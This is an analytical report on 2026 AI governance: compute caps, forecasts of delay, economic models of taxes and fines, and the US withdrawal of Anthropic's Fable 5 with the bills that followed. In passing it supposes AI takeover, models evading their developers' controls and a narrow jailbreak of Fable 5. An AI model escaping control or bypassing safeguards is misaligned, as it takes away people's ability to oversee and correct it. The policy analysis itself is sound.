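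Blocking models also leaves what Lifland calls a *software overhang*. While a company waits for approval, its researchers can keep improving algorithms, as during Anthropic's training delay. Competitors could steal these unused improvements before the company gets approval, and the company may advance suddenly once it does. A halt therefore has to cover algorithmic research too, and auditors can verify that this research has stopped only if they know how the company is using its compute.

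Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve models. He expects dangerous models to pass review and gain official endorsement. Companies might also avoid testing models on tasks where they could misbehave, so the public would learn less about what the models can do.

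The best reply is that reviewers can use several sources of evidence without having a complete science. The AI Futures Project suggests giving each assessor the same access as an employee and combining their estimates with the same weights for every company. This would reduce the influence of any one assessor who was careless or friendly to the company, but it would not help if none had a sound method. The project warned that a poorly run system could crowd out approaches that are harder to game.

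This objection seems stronger than the one about late braking, since moving the review earlier can't fix an unreliable review. But it mainly applies to depending on safety cases now. Westover wants to restrict AI research while people develop a science of risk assessment, and the AI Futures Project recommended starting with the simplest measures and moving towards risk limits later. A company could also face both a cap and safety reviews, so that the cap would provide some protection if the reviewers were wrong.

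### Where the estimates of delay come from

The AI Futures Project estimates these delays by using a model of AI progress to compare when a milestone arrives with and without a rule. The project has to decide how much progress each milestone requires, which is difficult for something that has never happened. Until August, it based its date for fully automated coding on METR's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

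The forecasters now prefer to use *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the extra speed doubles and extend the trend to the level they associate with full automation. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, the uplift would be 2 after six months and 3 after a year. Uplift is easier to relate to research than a time horizon is, but the forecasters still have to guess what level of uplift corresponds to full automation and whether the trend will last.

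The forecasts can also change abruptly. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 10 every forecaster in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

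An estimate of how long a cap would delay a milestone can be more reliable than the forecast dates with and without the cap, because some errors shift both dates equally. But the delay also depends on how far away the milestone is. A cap that halves the pace of progress would delay a milestone six months away by six months, and one two years away by two years. If full automation is closer than the forecasters think, a cap that starts in January will delay it by less than they estimate.

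Researchers also disagree about whether labor or compute is driving the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. That estimate favors rules that restrict research compute.

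Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Applying this to the cut from 64% to 19% gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow research. If labor stayed the same, software progress would run at 58% of its former speed. But AI systems that do research also run on the capped compute. If the cap reduced labor by the same proportion, progress would run at 30%. As AI replaces human researchers, the effect of a cap should move closer to this lower figure.

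### Slower growth in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also links compute to AI progress, but it does not forecast when AI will automate research. It starts from the observation that compute and METR's time horizon both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, with the time horizon doubling every seven months.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Let A be that efficiency and E the compute that researchers use for experiments. Algorithms then improve at the rate

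dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) E^λ,

where β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements and λ measures how much experiments help. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute. Halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted all the data fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The relationship flattened for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

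They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. These dates are illustrative, and the spending forecast is now more than a year old.

OpenAI's forecast involves slower growth in compute, but a cap on the share used for research would mainly lower the level of research compute. Suppose a company's total compute doubles every nine months. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% would set research compute back by 2.1 doublings, or about 19 months, after which it would grow as fast as before. In the study's model, the time horizon would eventually run about 19 months behind its old path. The delay would be smaller at first because the company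 keeps the algorithms it already has. This resembles the one-off cut in Richardson's equations.

A fixed ceiling would slow progress more. Westover suggests capping a company's spending on AI research at 10% of what it was spending on all compute at the end of 2026. Research compute could then grow only as chips became cheaper, so under the study's model the time horizon would eventually grow much more slowly.

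But the model explicitly rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. It assumes that compute for experiments, not human or AI labor, limits progress. METR's estimate that AI is already responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration casts doubt on this assumption, while Tadepalli's analysis makes it more plausible. If AI labor can substitute for experiments, slower growth in compute will delay progress less than the study projects, and this will happen when AI is improving fastest. A waiting period would still help, because it restricts the AI labor directly.

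## Models for choosing rules, taxes and fines

Anyone setting a cap or a waiting period has to choose a number, such as 15% of compute or 60 days, and weigh the danger a stricter rule would remove against its drawbacks. Economists and game theorists have modelled this choice for taxes, penalties and rules on compute. Their results depend heavily on who a disaster would hurt and how well safety research works.

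### Dividing one company's compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who decides how one frontier developer divides its compute. A share x goes to capability research, s to safety research and i to serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and total compute doubles every six months. The model covers the period in the AI Futures Project's example between fully automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts. That period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover.

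Let F be the company's capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the period, and S its stock of safety knowledge. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The term h is the danger of having a model of that capability in the world, and it builds up month by month. The term k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge reduces both, and adding 0.69 to S halves them. The regulator's task is to

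minimise H = ∫ λ dt

under three constraints. Customers may lose only a fixed amount of service, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and the company must eventually finish. The deadline stands in for a rival that might overtake. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of 1.39.

In the main case, customers may lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. That value rises with the square root of the compute they get, so the regulator can cut their share, i, from 45% until √(i/0.45) equals 0.885. This leaves customers with 35.2% and raises safety's share from 5% to 14.8%, while capability research keeps its share. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

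Better timing brings it down to 51%. In the best rule of this kind that Gan found, safety research gets more than a third of the compute at the start, and its share drops back to 5% about halfway through. Safety knowledge gained early protects against every later model. Giving a share of compute to safety research early on also takes less value from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then.

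If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same rule reduces it to 14%. In both cases the rule cuts cumulative hazard by just under half. The size of the cut depends mainly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% risk to 40%. The 40% figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a system of risk limits, which Gan chose to apply to a pause. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore results from that choice and is not evidence for it.

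### Whether customers or researchers should give up compute

Taking compute from capability research slows the dangerous activity and gives safety knowledge longer to build up, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that is freed when the company finishes that research. In the main case, customers' share of compute then jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot of compute for every month of delay.

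The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety research, starting from the 14.8% under the steady rule. Services lost are a share of what customers would have received over the 18 months.

| Source of the extra point | Cut in cumulative hazard | Services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it frees | 0.041 | 2.1% |
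| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.2% |

In the main case, taking the point from research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, but customers lose 68% more, so it is better to take it from customers. If customers could not use the freed compute, it would be better to take the point from research. The better choice changes when customers' final share is 63.5%.

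This conclusion is fragile. It reverses if capability research takes more than 64% of compute at full speed, and Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be lower, but Gan concludes that on those accounts the extra safety compute should come from capability research. The conclusion also reverses if additional compute loses its value to customers faster than the square root implies, and short-run evidence on how buyers respond to prices suggests that it does. It reverses again if the regulator is willing to cut customers' services by more than about 30%, because each further cut hurts them more. A regulator worried enough to demand such large cuts should therefore slow research as well.

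But slowing research can also increase risk. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, a smaller research share would by itself raise the total hazard, because the company would spend longer operating dangerous models and learn little in the extra time.

The most important assumption may be that the danger ends when the company reaches the final level of capability. In one test where the danger continues after that point, a steady rule with the same service budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

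### A tax equal to the harm

A regulator could instead tax companies for the risks they create and let them decide whether to go ahead. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to other people. Suppose a training run is worth $10 billion to a company and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost everyone else $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, and a tax of that size would make the company drop the run. If the run added only a quarter of a point, the tax would be $5 billion and the company would go ahead.

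Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that taxes on AI could also fund regulators and compensate people harmed by AI. The problems they discuss include leakage, in which the taxed activity moves elsewhere, and the difficulty of measuring the harm.

No government can tax every country's AI developers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary substitute. A matchmaker would find pairs of developers that could gain by sharing compute, data or research findings, arrange the deal and charge a fee, which it would spend on alignment research. Developers would use it because finding a compatible partner, agreeing on terms and checking compliance themselves would cost more than the fee. Any developer that later made deals without the matchmaker's knowledge would lose access to the deals it arranges.

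Such cooperation speeds up the race, so the fee has to cover the harm this does. Let τ be the time a developer spends on safety before deploying its system, a the speed of safety research and D the damage from an unsafe system. The chance that the system is safe is 1 − e^(−aτ). A deal multiplies the value of each partner's project by k. If that value otherwise grows at rate μ, each partner reaches the point of deployment about (k − 1)/μ sooner. Kapelko adds the two partners' time savings together, which gives

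fee = ae^(−aτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D.

If a = 0.5 per year, τ = 2 years, k = 1.05 and μ = 1 per year, the deal adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of an unsafe system. If such a system would cause $1 trillion in damage, the fee is $18 billion. Two companies worth $1 trillion each would gain $100 billion from the deal, so they would pay the fee.

But the fee exceeds their gain once the damage is more than $5.4 trillion, which is only about a twentieth of the world's annual output. The correct fee for a global catastrophe would therefore stop the deals. A Pigouvian tax should do this, since such deals do more harm than good, but it would then raise nothing for the safety fund. A lower fee would raise money for the fund but subsidise the race. Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperation far exceed any reasonable fee, which is plausible only for fairly small disasters.

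The fee also applies only to the extra speed that comes from arranged deals, so a developer that races without such a deal pays nothing, however much danger it creates.

The participating developers would govern the matchmaker through a voting system that lets them delegate their votes to experts. The matchmaker would publish all its income, grants and membership decisions, which would make favouritism easier to spot. But the members would set the fee they pay, so they would have a reason to keep it low.

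To calculate the fee, the matchmaker would need to know the likely damage, how fast safety research works and how much each deal speeds up development. Kapelko compares this to estimating the social cost of carbon and accepts that no standard measure exists. The matchmaker would also have to tell whether the research it funds improves safety or mainly makes models more capable. Kapelko proposes testing this by measuring how closely a project's results track models' general scores across many benchmarks, and the matchmaker would publish the result for every grant.

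The fund's success depends on that test. Kapelko proves that if none of the funded research leaks into capabilities, the fund eventually eliminates the "Suicide Region" in the economic model behind the proposal. This is the range of conditions in which developers rush to deploy a system ahead of a rival even though they expect deployment to do more harm than good. Progress is slow, because doubling the number of deals shortens the wait only by a factor of about 1.4. If too much of the research leaks, no number of deals is enough. In a stricter version of the calculation, any leakage means that adding deals eventually makes things worse.

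### When unsafe conduct spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, do not assume that firms work out their best strategy. Firms in their model copy whichever competitors are doing better. Two firms race at a time, and each is either always safe or always unsafe. The outcome depends on six quantities:

- W is the number of rounds a safe firm needs to finish.
- B is the prize for finishing first, which the firms split if they tie.
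- b is the income available in each round, which the firms divide according to their speed.
- c is what a safe firm pays for precautions in each round.
- s is the speed of an unsafe firm, compared with 1 for a safe firm.
- p is the chance that an unsafe firm suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

Suppose the prize is large and close, so that B/W is much bigger than b or c. Two safe firms each earn about B/2W per round. Two unsafe firms finish sooner and each earn about (1 − p)sB/2W. The firms therefore do better as a group if all are safe when

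p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe firm that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, which is worth (1 − p)sB/W per round. If a firm is equally likely to meet either kind, unsafe conduct earns 3s(1 − p) times as much as safe conduct. It therefore tends to spread when

p < 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe firms are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two conditions divide races into three zones.

| Risk of disaster, p | Conduct that spreads | Conduct that pays the firms best as a group |
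|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

A regulator is needed to make firms safer only in the middle zone, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. This zone widens as more firms compete, because a larger field is more likely to include an unsafe firm that beats the rest. Firms that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do not shrink the zone, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond. When the prize is distant, income from each round matters more and safe behavior spreads more easily, sometimes even where firms would earn more by taking risks.

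### When a safety rule does harm

In the low-risk zone, a rule that forces firms to be safe can make them worse off. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds and share an income of 4 per round. Safety costs a firm 1 per round, while unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast but face a 20% risk of disaster. If both firms are safe, each earns 50 + 2 − 1 = 51 per round. If both are unsafe, each can expect to earn 0.8 × (75 + 2) = 61.6. Enforcing safety therefore lowers each firm's expected earnings by 10.6 per round, or 17%, by slowing a race that was already safe enough for the firms. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

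The result depends on who suffers the disaster. In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the firm that took the risk. If each ruined firm also caused outsiders about 3,500 in damage, roughly a third of the prize, the gain from racing would disappear. Han and colleagues find that their thresholds for a nearby prize still hold when competitors share the losses from a disaster, but this finding doesn't account for harm to anyone outside the race.

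The way the model counts income matters even more, because the payoffs are averages per round and an unsafe race lasts only 67 rounds. Over the whole race, each safe firm earns 5,100 and each unsafe firm about 4,100. Counting per round makes sense for firms that go straight from one race to the next, but if the race happens only once, even a 1% risk of disaster makes safe conduct the better choice in this example, unless finishing early is valuable in itself.

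Over-regulation is therefore a reasonable worry for ordinary AI products, where a failure mostly harms the maker and another product soon follows, but it is a much weaker argument against regulating a race that could end in catastrophe for everyone.

### Fines, rewards and binding promises

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add penalties and rewards to the same race. A safe firm can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, but doing so also slows the safe firm somewhat. The penalty works like a fine, except that the rival loses speed instead of money. In the dilemma zone, such penalties reduce unsafe conduct, and strong ones can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. In the low-risk zone, penalties that slow the offender a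 lot and the punisher only a little suppress risk-taking that would have been worthwhile.

A safe firm can also speed up other safe firms. If a reward adds u to the recipient's speed and takes v from the giver's, rewarding firms tend to displace unsafe ones when

p > 1 − (1 + u − v)/(3s).

With s = 1.5, u = 3 and v = 1.5, they do so when the risk is above 44%, compared with 78% for firms that are merely safe. Rewards do not affect the low-risk zone, but firms that give them do worse than safe firms that accept rewards and give none. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better when it is clearly high.

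Rewards make some firms faster, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to slow AI development. The extra speed is harmless in the model, where only skipping precautions is dangerous, but it could do a great deal of harm if more capable AI systems are dangerous even when their developers take every known precaution.

A third option is to punish only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can agree before the race to act safely. The agreement holds only if both accept, and a firm that breaks it faces a penalty from its partner or an outside institution. A firm that declines can race unsafely without penalty, but it gains no head start over firms that would have kept the agreement, because they then race unsafely too.

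| | Low-risk zone | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for all unsafe conduct | Can suppress profitable risk-taking | Reduce unsafe conduct, even if costly to impose |
| Rewards for safe conduct | Do no harm | Work well only if they give much more speed than they cost |
| Penalties for broken promises | Most firms decline and take risks openly | Many firms promise, keep their word and punish cheats |

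Binding promises are attractive because firms themselves choose the conduct that suits the risk, so no regulator has to estimate it in advance. But the promises need a penalty for breaking them, and the White House Accord has none. When punishing is costly relative to its effect, some firms promise to be safe and then cheat.

This sorting relies on firms seeing which competitors prosper and copying them. They cannot learn that way about a disaster that happens once and leaves nobody to copy. Also, the freedom to decline is harmless only if a reckless firm mostly hurts itself.

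In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a version of this race. Raising the maximum risk that unsafe players faced from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose to be unsafe. Larger fines also lower the expected payoff of choosing to be unsafe, so they too may have less effect than the models suggest. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models play such races in more extreme ways than people do, so simulated players may be a poor substitute for people here.

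### Unknown hazards, imperfect regulators and outsiders

All these models assume that the danger is known. In Gan's model the regulator has exact formulas for the hazard, in Kapelko's the matchmaker needs a figure for the damage, and in Han's the risk affects firms through their earnings.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how uncertainty about one number, the productivity of safety research, can upset a regulator's plans. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the hazard near 1% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its compute to this research, each halving takes almost three months, and all of them take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, so the regulator might keep both promises.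 But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short even with all the compute, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

A regulator can fix compute shares so that models arrive on predictable dates, but the danger then depends on how well safety research goes. Limiting hazard instead fixes the danger, but the delay could be very long.

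The models also assume that whoever enforces the rule can do so accurately. The regulator in Gan's model sees how the company uses all its compute, but Anthropic says it plans its compute as a single pool, not by workload. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relies on rough labels from a single week. In Han's model of binding promises, the outside institution always punishes a firm that cheats and never gives in to lobbying. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways AI firms, users and regulators shape one another as a question for future research.

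Developers outside the rule are the hardest problem. In Gan's model of competing developers, three developers that race get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months. One developer holding back alone would achieve much less. Kapelko leaves national AI programmes as an open problem. They are unlikely to cooperate with each other, so they would lose little by staying away from Kapelko's matchmaker, and they could still be the first to deploy an unsafe system.

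Taking safety compute from customers avoids part of this problem. Gan's customer-funded rule leaves capability research unchanged, so each new level of capability arrives on its original date. A company could therefore adopt the rule without falling technically behind rivals that ignore it, although it would probably lose revenue. But because those dates don't change, the rule doesn't slow the race.

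## United States government power to hold back models

The regulators in these theoretical models choose a rule and then enforce it. The US government instead began with enforcement in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two AI models and got OpenAI to hold back a third, under criteria it did not publish. Several bills would set rules for using this power, but none had become law by early December.

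### Early access to new models

On June 2, Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its test for advanced models covers only hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and to work with officials on selecting those partners. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

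The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such a review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers may never be reviewed. The America First Policy Institute wants to close this gap by requiring companies to disclose any sufficiently capable system, whatever its stage of development.

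### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Lutnick cited export control powers, which usually keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, and told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers because it cannot check its users' nationality at scale, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains.

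In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The method essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is Anthropic's account of its own case, and the government's letter gave no details to compare it with.

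Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because of similar worries about hacking, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it previewed the model to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. But it said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

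### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner argues that no single step created a license, but the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to its delay two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that the system is voluntary. From the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument, describing the order's voluntary testing program as involuntary preapproval in practice.

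The order's disclaimer is the main evidence against the government having this power. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one. But the Commerce Department did not need a permit system, because it already had export controls. Anthropic complied within hours, so the episode did not settle whether a court would have upheld the letter.

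"Licensing" describes the effect on companies fairly well, but it makes the process sound better than it is, since license applicants can normally find out the requirements and appeal a refusal. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

### Holding back one company at a time

Anthropic could not sell its two best models for 19 days, while OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 and prepare GPT-5.6. A block on one company gives its rivals customers and time to catch up. It also gives them no reason to slow down, because they learn nothing from it about what Anthropic will do once the block ends. The request to OpenAI made the treatment more even, but the two restrictions overlapped for only about five days and neither applied to any other company.

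The June letter applied to Anthropic's own staff, but it restricted access by nationality, not by what they used the models for. American staff could presumably still use both models to help build the next ones, and the letter did not require Anthropic to stop training. If a new model makes research 6% faster, as in the earlier example, losing it completely for 19 days would set research back by about one day. OpenAI's limited preview restricted access for its customers but not for its own researchers.

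Reviewing every company's models would be fairer but would not slow the race much. If each release came 30 days later than planned, models would still arrive as close together as before, and companies would develop them at the same rate. The public would get each model 30 days later, which would give defenders some time to patch software. A company that submitted its model early, while finishing other launch work, might lose no time.

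Unlike the voluntary Accord, the government can make a company act on the day it is told to. The Commerce Department got a response in hours, well within the roughly four months suggested by the delayed version of Richardson's equations. But it had no published target, no measurement that others could check, and no rule connecting the measurement to the target.

### What secrecy does to trust

In early August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models but declined to publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions this left open, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

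Some secrecy is reasonable. A company that knew the exact hacking test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn something from the test. But the government could keep its tests secret and still announce which dangers it reviews models for, who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal.

Without those rules, a restriction cannot reassure rivals. In an assurance game, OpenAI would be more willing to hold back if it knew that Google faced the same limit, but it can't be sure of that under a secret framework. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials withdrew Fable because it was dangerous or because they disliked Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". Conner accepts that the action in June may have been legitimate,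 but he worries that a president could use the same power, without anyone finding out, to give one political party early access to a model or to hold back a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested.

Secrecy may also make developers less willing to cooperate. Anthropic had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but it still received an abrupt order. Another company might decide to show officials less, or to show them everything and ask permission, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

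### The bills that stalled in September

A statute could supply the missing rules. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care"), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

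On the same day, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Earlier that month, Republican John Kennedy had failed to get unanimous consent for the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate never voted on either bill itself, so these failures don't show how a majority would have voted.

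### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's five principles

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a frontier model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*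 (2026).

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. On the evidence Anthropic described, the government could hardly have persuaded a judge before the June withdrawal that Fable posed an imminent billion-dollar risk. Requiring that proof would have prevented a poorly explained order, but the same test could protect a model that really is dangerous. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage at some point in the next two years has an expected loss of $10 billion, but a judge might well not call the risk imminent.

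The October draft also omits automated research from its grounds for blocking a model, although such research drives the race. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for mandatory tests for four risks, including automated research that could accelerate the other three.

On November 30 Amodei went much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei thinks a law should contain:

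1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test every frontier model, and the government can block models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public".
3. Every frontier company has to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
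5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle's blocking power covers internal training and use as well as public release. The table compares this power with the June order and the October draft.

| | June order | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers who volunteer models above a classified level of hacking ability | Frontier developers | All frontier developers |
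| **What triggers a block** | Nothing in the order itself | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously hurt | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| **Who decides** | The NSA director sets the threshold | A judge | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| **What it limits** | Timing of release | Release and use | Release, internal training and use, and speed |

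Only the November principles would steer the race directly, and they are an outline without statutory language. They would assure each company that every rival faced the same limit, which a unilateral delay cannot do. Amodei, quoted by Stanton, argues for compulsion because one company operating unsafely could endanger the public even if most of the others operated safely.

### Objections and replies

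Companies might capture the process. Under the October draft, developers may pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator could still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. Licensing the evaluators, as Amodei proposed in November, would help because the government could revoke a careless evaluator's license. Having the government assign evaluators to companies would help more.

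Regulators will also make mistakes. Amodei concedes in his June essay that they often lack the information to make good decisions. The problem is worse when dangerous models are rare, because even a good test then produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 in 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Of every 100 models, the test would correctly flag 1.8 and wrongly flag 4.9, so nearly three quarters of all blocks would be errors. These errors are a reason to make blocks short and appeals quick. A mistaken three-week block costs a company some revenue, whereas a missed catastrophe may be irreversible.

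The dispute over state law is about what happens if Congress passes a weak law. A single national rule is simpler for companies, but it can remove stronger state protections. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Anthropic's October draft bill would nevertheless have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and he did not want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

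Blocking a model deprives people of its benefits. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and some of those who lost it would have been using it to find and fix software flaws. But customers can still use every other model, so the loss is the difference between the best model and the next best. A limit on the whole industry causes a larger loss because everyone waits longer for better medicine and cheaper software. A waiting period avoids part of this loss because it doesn't delay sales.

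Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the unpublished framework could remain the main federal check on new models for some time.

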